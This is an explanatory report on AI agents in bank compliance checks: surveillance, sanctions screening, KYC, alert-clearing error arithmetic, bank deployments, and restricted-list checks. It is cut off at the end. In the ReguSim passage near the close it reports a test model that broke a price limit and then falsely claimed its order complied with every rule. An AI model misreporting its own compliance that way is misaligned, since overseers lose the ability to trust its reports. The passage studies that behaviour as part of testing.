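# AI agents in financial compliance checks: restricted lists, surveillance and customer screening

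## What do these checks do, and where would an AI agent fit in?

Banks and brokers run compliance checks on their own trades, staff, customers and payments. Some checks stop a forbidden trade before it happens. Others review past orders and messages for signs of market abuse, or compare the names of customers and payees with government sanctions lists. Software usually makes the first pass and raises alerts that must then be resolved. Many alerts are false positives, meaning the flagged activity or match is innocent, and compliance staff have long worked through alerts by hand. Some firms are now passing parts of this work to AI agents, which here means language models that plan steps, call tools such as databases, and act on the results to reach a set goal.

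### Inside information, barriers and lists

Suppose a company called Alder wants to take over a listed competitor, Birch, and hires a bank to advise it. Alder plans to offer Birch's shareholders well above the market price. For some weeks, only Alder, its advisers and perhaps Birch's board know about the plan. Anyone who buys Birch shares in those weeks will probably make money when the offer becomes public, at the expense of whoever sold them. The plan is material non-public information, meaning information about an issuer that is not public and that a reasonable investor would consider important. The bank legitimately needs this information to advise Alder, but it may also trade shares for its own account, manage clients' money, publish research on Birch and employ thousands of people with brokerage accounts.

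Leaks can start a long way from the deal team. The SEC's *Tender Offers* (1980), a release by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the case of an employee of a financial printer, Chiarella, who worked out from confidential material which companies were about to receive bids. Chiarella bought their shares and sold them at a profit as soon as the bids became public. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in March 1980, holding that mere possession of such information created no duty to disclose it. That September the SEC adopted Rule 14e-3, which is specific to takeover bids made as tender offers. Once a bidder has taken a substantial step towards an offer, anyone who holds material non-public information about it that came from either side must disclose the information or keep out of the shares. (The bidder itself may still buy.)

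Read literally, that rule would apply to a bank whose trading desk bought Birch shares without knowing about the Alder mandate, because the bank, as a legal person, had the information and bought the shares. So the SEC wrote an exception. To use it, the bank must prove that the individuals who made the investment decision did not know about the bid, and that it had reasonable procedures to keep them from trading on such information. Brokers have a wider duty that covers all inside information. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2017), requires them to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures" reasonably designed to prevent misuse of that information.

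The basic procedure is an information barrier, which older documents call a Chinese wall. NASD (1991), then the self-regulatory body for US brokers, set out the minimum elements in a joint memorandum with the New York Stock Exchange. Firms keep trading and sales staff physically apart from departments that regularly receive confidential information, restrict access to records, and supervise any information that has to pass between the two sides. For example, the deal team may want the view of the bank's own research analyst on Birch, but the request alone could reveal the deal. The bank then brings the analyst "over the wall". It records the analyst's name and department, the date, the issuer and who asked, and from then on treats the analyst as a temporary member of the deal team.

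Barriers sometimes fail, so firms back them up with two lists. A watch list is a confidential list of securities that compliance staff monitor without barring trades. A restricted list covers securities in which the firm bars some or all trading, research or advice, and the firm circulates it so that employees know what they may not do. Birch goes on the watch list when the bank takes the mandate and moves to the restricted list much later, typically when the bid is about to become public. The SEC explained in 1980 that firms delayed this step because they believed a restricted list often worked as a "tip-sheet", from which the market would learn at once that the firm knew something about the company.

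So no rule in the order system stops anyone at the bank from buying Birch during the weeks when the secret is worth most. A trader outside the barrier may buy it properly, so somebody has to look at the trades afterwards and judge whether the buyer knew. Once Birch is on the restricted list, the job is closer to a deterministic check, a fixed rule in ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. The entry still has to specify what is barred, because a firm may forbid recommendations of a share, or solicited orders, or unsolicited ones too.

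Both lists must be kept current, because even a perfect comparison with an outdated list can give the wrong answer. FINRA, which succeeded NASD, reported in 2019 that some firms had not updated theirs on time. The 1991 memorandum also lets a firm leave out why it added a security, provided it records a contact person who can explain. A reviewer who sees only the entry, whether a person or a program, may therefore have to ask that contact.

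### The other checks

Trade surveillance is the review of orders and trades, often together with messages, for signs of insider dealing or manipulation. For the Birch mandate, it means checking who bought before the announcement and whether the purchase fits that account's habits. In the United States, FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires brokers to review trades for the accounts of the firm, its staff and certain relatives, such as spouses, and to investigate suspect trades promptly. The European counterpart is Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Prevention and detection of market abuse*. The UK version requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions to maintain effective systems for detecting suspicious orders and trades, and to notify the Financial Conduct Authority without delay when they have a reasonable suspicion. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission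 Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) sets detailed standards that extend the monitoring to modified or cancelled orders. Cancelled orders matter because some manipulators place orders and withdraw them before they trade.

Communications surveillance checks emails and chats for signs of the same misconduct. The FINRA rule requires brokers to have procedures for reviewing their incoming and outgoing written correspondence and their internal messages. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the relevant licence, must be responsible for the review, and there must be written evidence of it. A keyword search will find the phrase "inside information", but a person passing a tip is unlikely to write that. They could instead write "Have a look at Birch before Thursday", which a language model might be better at catching than a keyword search.

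Before signing anything, the bank checks for conflicts: whether it already advises Birch or another company that wants to buy Birch, and whether it holds a large stake in either. The SEC has described a persistent conflict between a broker's obligations to clients who give it confidential information and the possible misuse of that information. Research creates another conflict, since a bank that hopes to win Alder's business has a reason to publish favorable research on Alder. An SEC order in the Federal Register (2015) approved FINRA Rule 2241, which broadened firms' duty to identify and manage conflicts of this kind.

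Know your customer (KYC) is the duty to identify customers, understand their business and keep that knowledge current. Before advising Alder, the bank has to establish that Alder exists, who owns and controls it, and where its money comes from. It also has to notice if any of this changes. The US duty rests on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), the Act's purpose is to make financial institutions keep appropriate records and file certain reports on currency transactions and customer relationships. Errors in KYC cause errors in later checks. If the file gives the wrong owner, the bank screens the wrong name, and if it misdescribes the business, the bank misjudges what a normal payment looks like.

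Sanctions screening compares customers and payments with government lists of people and entities that banks are barred from dealing with. The law forbids the dealing itself, and screening helps a bank catch it in time. Because names can be spelled in many ways, the software looks for near matches as well as exact ones. In 2020, OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, scored each name with one algorithm that compared strings of letters and another that compared sounds. A minimum score of 100 returned only exact matches, while a minimum of 50 returned every name the tool rated at least half similar. Banks also have to choose a threshold for their own software. A lower threshold catches more disguised names but also flags more innocent ones, which makes the real matches harder to find.

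Transaction monitoring is the automated review of payments for signs of money laundering or other crime. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, describes systems that apply fixed rules and systems that adapt to a customer's history or peer group. Its example of a bad rule is a filter that flags only daily cash above $10,000. US banks must report cash transactions above that amount, so people who want to avoid a report deposit slightly less, and the filter misses them. Better filters flag, for example, cash between $7,000 and $10,000, or deposits of $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days.

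### From alert to report

Nine days before the Birch announcement, an employee in the bank's settlements department buys Birch shares worth four times his usual trade. Birch is on the watch list, so the surveillance system raises an alert.

The alert goes first to a level-1 reviewer, who either clears it, meaning that it needs no further action, or sends it to a level-2 investigator. The reviewer pulls up the account's history, recent news about Birch and the employee's role. In 1991, NASD named some of the criteria for this review: the timing of the trade, whether the employee was trading short-term, and whether the size was out of pattern. It also warned that a firm might fall short if it let a trade pass merely because the employee worked in a "non-sensitive" department, a reason a tired reviewer might give for clearing this alert.

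At level 2, an investigator considers what the employee could have known, reads his messages and perhaps speaks to the contact person on the watch list. If a reasonable suspicion remains, a European firm must send the authorities a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. Under European Commission standards, the firm must not hold reports back to send several together, or let the employee learn that a report exists. A US broker with an investment banking business reports its internal investigations to FINRA every quarter, and has five business days to report one that found insider dealing or manipulation.

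Most alerts stop well short of this, as they are meant to under the European standards. The law requires a case-by-case judgement, so a firm should not report every trade that sets off an alert. It must keep for five years its analysis of the suspicious trades it examined and its reasons for reporting them or not. One purpose of this record is to let the firm notice later if trades that it found harmless individually form a suspicious pattern together. Clearing a trade without recording a usable reason defeats that purpose, whether a person or an AI agent cleared it.

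Sanctions alerts are handled differently, often while a payment waits. Under the steps OFAC recommends, updated in September 2026, the reviewer first establishes which list the alert refers to and whether the target is a named party or something broader, such as a whole country. For a named party, the reviewer compares everything on the list entry (aliases, birth date, passport number, address) with everything the bank knows or can ask for. The match may be false, for example because a customer shares a name with a sanctioned ship. If the reviewer can reasonably determine that it is false, the payment may go ahead. If the match is valid and no licence or exemption applies, the bank must freeze the property or refuse the transaction, depending on the sanctions involved, and report to OFAC within 10 business days. Software can flag innocent parties, and an official answer headed *I just received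 an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* says this is where "human intervention becomes critical".

In the United States, banks report suspected money laundering by filing a suspicious activity report. The FFIEC manual gives the thresholds for filing: insider abuse in any amount, suspected crimes of $5,000 or more with an identifiable suspect, suspected crimes of $25,000 or more without one, and transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank has reason to suspect of laundering or of having no lawful purpose. After filing, the bank keeps watching the account and may have to report again.

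### Four jobs for an agent

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists "Trade and AML Surveillance Agents" among the types of AI agent that brokers are beginning to explore. He describes these trade and anti-money laundering (AML) agents as systems that autonomously monitor alerts or trading activity, with varying levels of human oversight. That description covers at least four jobs, and the consequences of an agent's mistake differ greatly between them.

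An agent may raise alerts, for example by reading the week's chats and flagging the message about Birch and Thursday. If it misses that message, reviewers get no alert and can't correct the mistake unless another system catches the same conduct. An agent that can only add alerts to those from the existing rules cannot directly make detection worse, but it can still produce more alerts than reviewers can handle.

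An AI agent may gather evidence on an alert that already exists. For the settlements employee, it would collect two years of trades, the news on Birch, and any messages to or from the deal team, and put them in a file for a person to make the decision. The danger is that the file looks complete but leaves out the one message that mattered. Ruppert notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced reviewer may know, for example, that this employee shares a flat with someone on the deal team, even if that isn't written down anywhere.

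An agent may recommend a decision. For example, it writes "clear: consistent with earlier purchases of industrial shares", and a reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. This arrangement, in which a person must approve an agent's output before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. How much protection it gives depends on whether the reviewer re-examines the case.

Finally, the agent may clear alerts itself, so that it closes the settlements alert without a person seeing it. Firms can limit this power, for example by letting an agent clear only sanctions alerts in which the birth date and nationality both differ from the list entry, and sending all others to a person. Even within such limits, a wrong clearance becomes a miss, meaning a real match or real misconduct that the firm failed to flag, or flagged and wrongly cleared. The EU standards on market abuse require "an appropriate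 level of human analysis" but don't specify how much that is.

Moving an agent from one job to the next may require only a change to a workflow setting. That change can remove the final human review even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

### The arithmetic of rare events

How good would an agent have to be before a bank let it clear alerts? An invented example shows why the obvious measure, the share of alerts it gets right, is a poor guide. (Measured error rates for sanctions alerts are a separate matter.)

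In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 alerts, 100 are real and 9,900 are false positives. A cautious agent wrongly clears 2% of the real alerts, so it misses 2 and passes on 98. It correctly clears 95% of the false positives, or 9,405, and passes on the other 495. Investigators receive 593 alerts instead of 10,000, and about one in six is real, up from one in a hundred. The agent was right on 9,503 alerts (98 + 9,405), an accuracy of 95.03%.

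The next comparison is between an agent that clears alerts more readily, wrongly clearing 20% of the real ones and correctly clearing 97% of the rest, and a program that clears every alert.

| | Real alerts missed | Alerts sent to investigators | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 2 | 593 | 95.03% |
| Bolder agent | 20 | 377 | 96.83% |
| Program that clears everything | 100 | 0 | 99.00% |

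The ranking by accuracy is exactly the reverse of the ranking by misses. The program that does no checking ranks first on accuracy because 99% of the alerts were innocent. Accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how a program handles innocent alerts, and missing every real case lowers it by at most one percentage point.

Accuracy also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A false positive that reaches an investigator takes perhaps an hour to resolve, and sometimes holds up an honest customer's payment. A miss can mean money reaches a sanctioned company, or an insider dealer goes undetected and tries again, aside from the question of who is held responsible. In the table, the bolder agent saves 216 investigations but adds 18 misses, so a bank should prefer it only if one miss is less bad than 12 extra investigations. That seems very unlikely for most sanctions or insider-dealing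 cases. It is more plausible for small and doubtful payments, where the investigators' time might be better spent elsewhere, so a single error target for every kind of alert makes little sense.

Misses are also hard to find afterwards. The cautious agent cleared 9,407 alerts, 2 of which were real. A quality team that re-reads 100 of the cleared alerts at random has about a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would have to re-read about 7,300, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

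Testing before launch is limited by the same scarcity. Suppose the bank runs the agent on 100 past alerts that proved real, and it wrongly clears 2. The observed error rate is 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Adding thousands of innocent alerts would not narrow that range. The bank would need more real ones, which it may not have. Those it does have are cases that somebody caught, so they may well be easier to detect than the ones that were missed.

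## Which compliance work have banks given to agents?

Banks have mostly used agents to gather evidence. In the cases they have described publicly, agents collect records about an alert, a customer or a supplier, and some also draft a recommendation, but a staff member makes the decision. A few banks are building agents that raise alerts. None of the published accounts describes an agent that clears alerts on its own, though Goldman Sachs's technology chief has said that processes with no human step are an aim.

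### Trade surveillance at Deutsche Bank

In late February 2026, Deutsche Bank was working with Google Cloud on a language model to spot anomalies in orders, trades and market moves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). The system would pass each anomaly to a compliance officer to investigate. PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank and Google Build AI Agents to Patrol Trading*, which summarises the same reporting, adds that the bank planned for the system to monitor the messages of traders and salespeople for unusual actions, such as forwarding confidential information to a personal email address.

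This agent raises alerts. *Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank test agentic AI for trade surveillance* (AI News, 2026) describes such systems as an additional layer of monitoring, which would leave the older rules running.

About a week later, two of the bank's managers described dbSherpa, a tool that runs only after an alert has been raised. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) interviewed John McGinn, head of compliance controls and insights, and Sanjay-Kumar Tripathi, head of surveillance technology, for *The Banking Brief*, a newsletter from the research firm Evident. The tool uses Google's Gemini model mostly as Google supplies it, and the bank's engineers focused on the workflow around the model.

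Suppose the surveillance system flags a trader for possible spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to mislead the market. One agent gathers the trading records, the market data and the trader's messages. Another writes a commentary "that leads to a decision", in McGinn's words. A critic agent then reviews the draft several times before the result goes to an analyst, who decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. The workflow uses ordinary software instead of the language model for anything deterministic, such as a sum.

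So dbSherpa gathers evidence and, through the commentary, comes close to recommending a decision. The bank credits it with helping to cut false positives by 25%. That figure is hard to interpret, because a tool that starts after an alert has fired can't stop it from firing. The reduction may come from using a language model instead of keyword lists to flag messages. Or the bank may be counting only the alerts that reach an analyst, which would mean software is clearing some alerts before an analyst sees them. McGinn and Tripathi don't explain which.

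They do not explain how widely the bank uses dbSherpa either. McGinn mentions "millions of messages and trades a day", but that may be the volume the whole surveillance system handles. The bank plans to hand more surveillance tasks to agents over time.

### Three agents and an assessor

Deutsche Bank has published a clearer division of labor for another control, its checks on suppliers. Banks rely on outside companies for such things as software and data storage, and they ask those companies for evidence that their controls meet the bank's standards. Deutsche Bank's *From tools to agents* describes three agents, already in use, that review this evidence in sequence:

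1. The first agent retrieves the control questions that are relevant to the supplier. For a company that stores customer data, one question might be whether it encrypts its backups.
2. The second analyses the documents that the supplier has submitted, such as its encryption policy.
3. The third proposes an outcome, for example that the supplier meets the standard.

A trained assessor then reviews the proposal and can edit or override it before the decision becomes final.

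The assessor's power to override works best against a wrong answer. If the third agent accepts an encryption policy that expired two years ago, the assessor can open the policy and see the date. An error by the first agent is harder to catch. If it fails to retrieve the question about backups, the second agent has no reason to look for evidence on them, and the assessor would notice the gap in the proposal only by knowing that the question belonged there.

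The bank says this design improves speed and consistency, but it gives no measurements. It also doesn't report how often assessors override the agents. A low override rate would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agents are usually right or that the assessors usually agree without checking.

### Goldman Sachs

Goldman's work on trading surveillance seems to be at an earlier stage. Bloomberg Law reported in February that the bank was looking to use agents for it, and AI News called the work exploratory. The agents would scan with some independence for signs of misconduct, including patterns that fit no clear rule, and staff would review what they flagged. Neither report gives a launch date or results.

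More is known about Goldman's agents for taking on new clients, a process that includes KYC checks. The bank is building them with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an interview for American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, chief information officer Marco Argenti explained why ordinary software isn't enough, even though KYC mostly means collecting set documents and comparing them with databases. He said the bank employs thousands of people on such work because of the exceptions, such as a client's driving licence that is about to expire or a detail that doesn't match. Rules can deal with most cases, but in a process with 100 million transactions, an exception rate of 1% leaves a million for someone to sort out.

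Engineers from both companies designed the agents by watching how the bank's staff did the work and where it stalled. The agents read documents, extract the names of people and companies, and determine whether the bank needs another document. Argenti calls these "micro decisions within boundaries". In Argenti's example, a client and the client's spouse both own part of a company, and the agent works out that the spouse needs a separate KYC check.

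If the agent wrongly concludes that the spouse needs no check, the bank may never screen the spouse. Goldman keeps a human in the loop, but a reviewer who sees only the finished file may not realise that a name is missing.

Argenti also said that rules and agents together can get "really close to 100%". In context, this seems to mean the share of the work that the combined system can handle, not its accuracy.

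Anthropic's head of financial services, Jonathan Pelosi, told the same outlet that no AI system can guarantee zero errors, and that Claude's outputs cite their sources so that staff can trace conclusions to the data. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommended adding checks in ordinary software. If the model extracts a settlement amount, a program can compare it with the ledger. Such checks suit trade accounting, the other half of Goldman's project, better than KYC, where no ledger can confirm that a client's description of their wealth is plausible.

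Argenti thinks agents are no easier to fool than people, noting that fraudsters usually succeed by tricking staff, whose attention drops after lunch or late in a shift. That is a fair point about people, but Argenti gave no data comparing them with agents. Argenti favors combining human judgement with software that monitors constantly.

With that combination, Argenti said, the same group of people could handle "five to ten times the cases". If each person still reviewed every case, one that used to take an hour would have to take 6 to 12 minutes. Much of the saving could come from searches and typing that the reviewer no longer does, but it could also come from less time spent thinking about the case.

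By October, the bank's stated goal was more ambitious. At a conference in Turin, Argenti said the bank was aiming for "straight-through processing", meaning large processes that run from end to end with no human step (Constantin, 2026, *Goldman’s Marco Argenti*). He was talking about the bank's processes in general and did not say that KYC would be one of them. Constantin writes that the bank assumes its models will make mistakes and designs its systems with that in mind.

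### Other banks

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a much smaller bank than Goldman, uses agents on live alerts. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported in June that they halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. The supplier, Verafin, names two of the agents, one for sanctions alerts and one for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on higher-risk customers. FNBO's compliance officer, David Dawson, describes using agents to gather evidence, as much for consistency as for speed. He said that investigators who gather information by hand from many systems begin with "variable starting points", and that agents have been the answer.

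Two larger projects were less advanced. In May, the banking software company FIS (2026) announced that BMO and Amalgamated Bank were "in development" with an agent for money-laundering cases, which FIS was building with Anthropic. FIS said the agent would gather evidence from a bank's core systems, compare the activity with known patterns of laundering, and bring the highest-risk cases to investigators. FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reported that FIS opened the agent to all US banks in October, though this does not show that banks were using it. The time savings for Amalgamated reported in November by PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) were still projections.

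Ranking cases by risk can have a similar effect to clearing them. If investigators have time for 50 cases a day and the agent ranks a real one 400th, they may not reach it for more than a week, or at all if new cases keep going in above it. The effect depends largely on whether the bank still requires someone to examine every case.

HSBC (2026) plans to use generative and agentic AI to detect financial crime risks earlier, but it has not said which checks the agents will perform or who will review their output. Financial crime is one of the first areas covered by a partnership with Google Cloud, announced on 17 June, which HSBC expects to produce more than 200 new uses of AI across the bank over two years.

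PYMNTS also reports that Santander and other banks are working with the software company ThetaRay to add agents to their anti-money-laundering controls. It says Nomura and an unnamed global bank were considering whether to train surveillance models together, and perhaps to share ideas with a regulator. Confirmed cases of misconduct are scarce, so pooling them could give the banks more to test a model on.

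The table sorts the main cases by stage and by the agent's job.

| Bank | Work | Stage | Agent's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | Investigating trade alerts (dbSherpa) | In use, extent unclear | Gathers evidence, drafts commentary |
| Deutsche Bank | Spotting anomalies in orders and trades | In development, February 2026 | Raises alerts |
| Deutsche Bank | Reviewing suppliers' controls | In use | Recommends |
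| Goldman Sachs | Trading surveillance | Exploratory, February 2026 | Raises alerts |
| Goldman Sachs | Client onboarding and KYC | In development, early 2026 | Gathers evidence, makes small decisions |
| FNBO | Sanctions alerts, enhanced due diligence | In use | Gathers evidence |
| BMO and Amalgamated | Money-laundering cases | In development, May 2026 | Gathers evidence, ranks cases |
| HSBC | Financial crime detection | Announced, June 2026 | Not specified |

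### How real is the adoption?

In *An agentic bank?*, an October feature for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because the term has no clear definition and there is no way to gauge the return on investment.

The banks' accounts support the complaint about definitions. Deutsche Bank defines an agent as a system that understands a goal, determines the steps and acts across different systems. But its supplier review runs three agents in a fixed order, so people seem to have chosen the main steps in advance. A stricter reader might call that a workflow with a language model at each stage. Kevin Blair, chief executive of the US regional bank Pinnacle Financial Partners, told S&P Global (2026) that the bank had already deployed AI "use cases" in anti-money laundering, which could mean agents or something much simpler.

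PYMNTS found that 23.4% of US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, across all industries, were piloting or fully using agentic AI. A 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the share of industry respondents "adopting" it at 52%, according to Tax Heal's *HSBC expands AI banking partnership with Google Cloud*. Neither figure is specific to compliance. The surveys also covered different populations, and "adopting" may include firms that have barely started.

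Customer counts are even less informative. Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers, as PYMNTS reported in November. But a bank whose programmers use Claude to write code would count as a customer. Barclays runs about 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, though not necessarily for compliance.

Mousavizadeh and Ayles count the agentic tools that 50 large banks announced in 2025. The ten banks that rank highest in Evident's AI index launched more than 40% of them, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. This suggests that the activity is concentrated in those ten banks, though they may just publicize more of their tools.

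Argenti partly agrees with the sceptics about returns. In the talk that Constantin covered, Argenti said that Goldman used to track measures such as how often its developers committed code, but nobody could trace those measures to dollars. Argenti added that this had changed in the previous six months or so, with teams finishing three-month projects in two. This is evidence about building software, and returns on compliance work are harder to establish because much of the benefit would be catching misconduct that the bank would otherwise have missed.

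Evident had earlier reported that banks were overpromising on agents and underdelivering, according to Finadium's *Evident*. Even BNY and Capital One, which had launched some agents, kept people involved at every step. One executive said that the more complex an agent's task, the harder it was to monitor the agent and find where it went wrong. Another said the hardest part was connecting agents to the bank's mainframes and other systems.

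The sceptics are probably right about the headline numbers, which contain little information about compliance. Their case is weaker against FNBO and dbSherpa, where named officers describe specific tasks that agents now do. Those tasks are narrower than the phrase "agentic bank" suggests.

### What the banks leave out

None of these banks has published a miss rate for its agents, and the figures they do give can't be used as a substitute. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real, Deutsche Bank's 25% cut would reduce false positives from 9,900 to 7,425. The bank would report the same 25% whether it missed none of the real alerts or 20 of them. Making an old rule less sensitive can also cut false positives.

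FNBO's figure also doesn't show whether investigators' decisions got better or worse. Investigators who spend half as long on an alert may be making the same decisions with less typing. Their decisions may be better if the agent finds records they used to overlook, or worse if they have stopped looking beyond the agent's file.

The banks also don't say how many known real cases they used in testing, how often staff reject an agent's draft, or whether anyone re-reads a sample of closed alerts, all of which would help outsiders judge the systems. Published tests of similar systems can give a rough idea of accuracy, but a bank's own miss rate also depends on its data, settings and reviewers.

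Banks have some good reasons to say little about what their agents miss. A detailed account would help money launderers, and with so few confirmed cases, a bank may not know its agent's miss rate precisely. But a bank could still state how many past cases of real misconduct it tested the agent on and how many the agent missed, without revealing what kind they were.

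## Can an agent check a trade against a restricted list?

A bank doesn't need an agent to check most orders against a restricted list. The order and the list use the same codes for securities, and ordinary software can compare them almost instantly. An agent may help when neither the order nor the list shows how the two are linked, for example because a subsidiary has a different name from its parent, or when someone has written an exemption in free text.

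Suppose the bank has just moved Birch to its restricted list. The entry bars the bank and its staff from dealing in securities of Birch or any company it controls, or in derivatives on those securities. It exempts regular savings plans that began before Birch joined the list. That afternoon, an employee in the technology department asks for permission to buy $5,000 of bonds in Kestrel Finance, a company that Birch bought four years ago and did not rename.

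### From the request to the security

If the employee enters the bond's ISIN, the standard 12-character code for a security, a deterministic check is enough to identify the bond. A language model could make this step worse. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a paper on agents in asset management, notes that identical calls to a model can give different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A bank might then block a trade and allow the same trade a minute later, and it would struggle to defend either decision.

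Requests that arrive as chat messages are harder for ordinary software. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives two messages that request the same option on a basket of Apple, Amazon and Microsoft shares. The terms are in a different order, and the amount is "1500K" in one message and "1.5mm" in the other. Ordinary software would need rules for every such variation, but a language model can turn both messages into the same labelled fields. Software can then look up each share on the restricted list.

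Shen also notes that an agent may confuse Apple (AAPL) with Apple Hospitality REIT (APLE). If only Apple were restricted, that mistake would let a barred trade through. The bank can show the employee the full name and code that the agent chose, then have the order system refuse any order with a different code.

For an exchange-traded option, the reference data identify the underlying share, so software can link the option to Birch. It can also calculate what percentage of a fund is in Birch shares, though someone must decide what percentage matters. A custom swap may mention Birch only in the text of the contract, so checking it is better suited to an agent than to ordinary software. These instruments matter because people can use any of them to profit from the bid. The law firm Proskauer's summary of a 2012 SEC staff report lists credit default swaps, loans, warrants and bond options among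 the instruments that brokers were adding to their reviews.

### From the security to the corporate family

The ISIN leads to Kestrel Finance, which is not on the list. To block the purchase, the system must also connect Kestrel to Birch, which it cannot do from their names alone.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) measured how often software finds such links. Its benchmark uses US federal contract records for the 2025 fiscal year, in which suppliers report their own ultimate parent. It contains 54,864 pairs of companies from 10,307 corporate families, with three false pairs for every true one. In 55% of the true pairs, the two names are identical apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation. In another 21.5%, they share a distinctive word. The remaining 23.5% share no distinctive word, as with Blue Aerospace LLC and its owner, HEICO Corp.

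The strongest of four methods that compare letters or words found every link between identical names, about half of those with a shared word, and only 4.2% of those without one. Gupta also tried an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings are close together, and it found 4.7% of the links without a shared word. Addresses and phone numbers helped little because many parents are holding companies that do no business of their own. Only 5.9% of the parents appeared in the data as suppliers, so the others had no address to compare.

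Large systems usually fail when selecting which pairs of companies to compare. The full set of 114,230 companies would make 6.5 billion pairs, so software first picks out plausible candidates. Gupta tried seven ways of doing this, and together they missed 93.2% of the links between companies whose names had no word in common. A restricted-list check can avoid this problem, since one issuer and a list of 500 names make only 500 pairs. It still has to recognise the right pair, and the names alone aren't enough for that. Sanctions screening is different because much of the difficulty there comes from different spellings of the same name.

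The link between a subsidiary and its parent is often public, though. US listed companies attach a schedule of subsidiaries to their annual reports. Using these schedules, Gupta confirmed 64.2% of 794 links between companies whose names share no word. When Gupta used a randomly chosen company's schedule instead, the rate fell to 0.16%. An agent might be good at searching such filings, but Gupta did not test whether large language models already know these links or can find them.

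Even official sources are incomplete and sometimes disagree. The schedules leave out minor subsidiaries. Gupta compared the parents listed for 248 suppliers in the contract archive with those in the same registry's online service, and 18.5% were substantively different. Some of the differences came from recent changes of ownership, which a model relying on its training data could also miss.

The bank can do this research before any order arrives. An agent compiles a table of each issuer's subsidiaries, former names and security codes, with the filing that supports each link. A person reviews the table, and software then checks every order against it. The bank can correct a wrong link once for all later orders, and the order check remains deterministic. In the example, the table links Kestrel to Birch.

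### The entry and its exemptions

If the bank stores the entry's scope as separate fields, software can apply it. Here, the buyer is an employee, the issuer is a company that Birch controls, and the purchase came after the listing, so the entry bars it. If a compliance officer has written the scope as a paragraph, an agent can propose the fields and the officer can correct them when adding the entry.

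The employee replies that the purchase belongs to a monthly savings plan. The plan's records show that it began 14 months ago at $500 a month, and that the employee raised the amount to $5,000 last week. Software can confirm that the plan began before the listing date. It takes judgement to decide whether it is still the same "regular" plan after a tenfold increase, and the timing is suspicious. The agent can find the increase and report it to a compliance officer, who should decide.

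*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models apply stated rules to orders. It used 256 orders that an older model had submitted in a simulated market. A deterministic program had rejected half of them. Four newer models received each order with the rules and the state of the account, and judged whether the program would accept it. In other versions of the test, the models also saw the trader's explanation, with or without an explicit instruction to check the order. The table gives the percentage of invalid orders that each model accepted.

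| Model | Rules, account and order | With the trader's explanation | With the explanation and an instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

The models accepted some orders that broke the rules on cash, holdings or leverage, but none that broke price limits or the ban on reselling shares the same day. They rarely rejected a valid order. The test did not include restricted lists, so its error rates don't carry over directly. The program's decisions were the answer key, so it could not be marked wrong. Still, ordinary code can apply these rules, and most of the models accepted more than a tenth of the invalid orders.

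The trader's explanation had a clear effect only on Claude Fable, which accepted 19 of the 128 invalid orders when the explanation was included and 8 when it was not. Such explanations can be plainly wrong. In one case, the older model wrote that a price had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, then submitted a sale and claimed that the sale complied with every rule. The employee's remark about a savings plan is also an explanation from someone who wants approval. A bank could have the agent compare the plan's records with the entry before reading the remark.

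Software can make the final decision from these findings. It allows the trade if the entry doesn't bar it, blocks it if the entry does and no exemption could apply, and refers it to a compliance officer if an exemption or the issuer's ownership is in doubt. The Kestrel request is referred because of the savings plan. If the agent can refer a trade but can't release one that the software has blocked, most of its mistakes at this stage will only take up a reviewer's time. The check can still miss a restricted trade if an ownership link is missing from the table.

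### Related companies outside the family

Suppose the employee asks to buy shares in Cedar instead, a listed competitor that Birch does not own. The table of corporate families gives no reason to stop the purchase. But when the bid for Birch becomes public, investors may decide that Cedar is the next target and push up its price. Trading in one company on inside information about another is called shadow trading.

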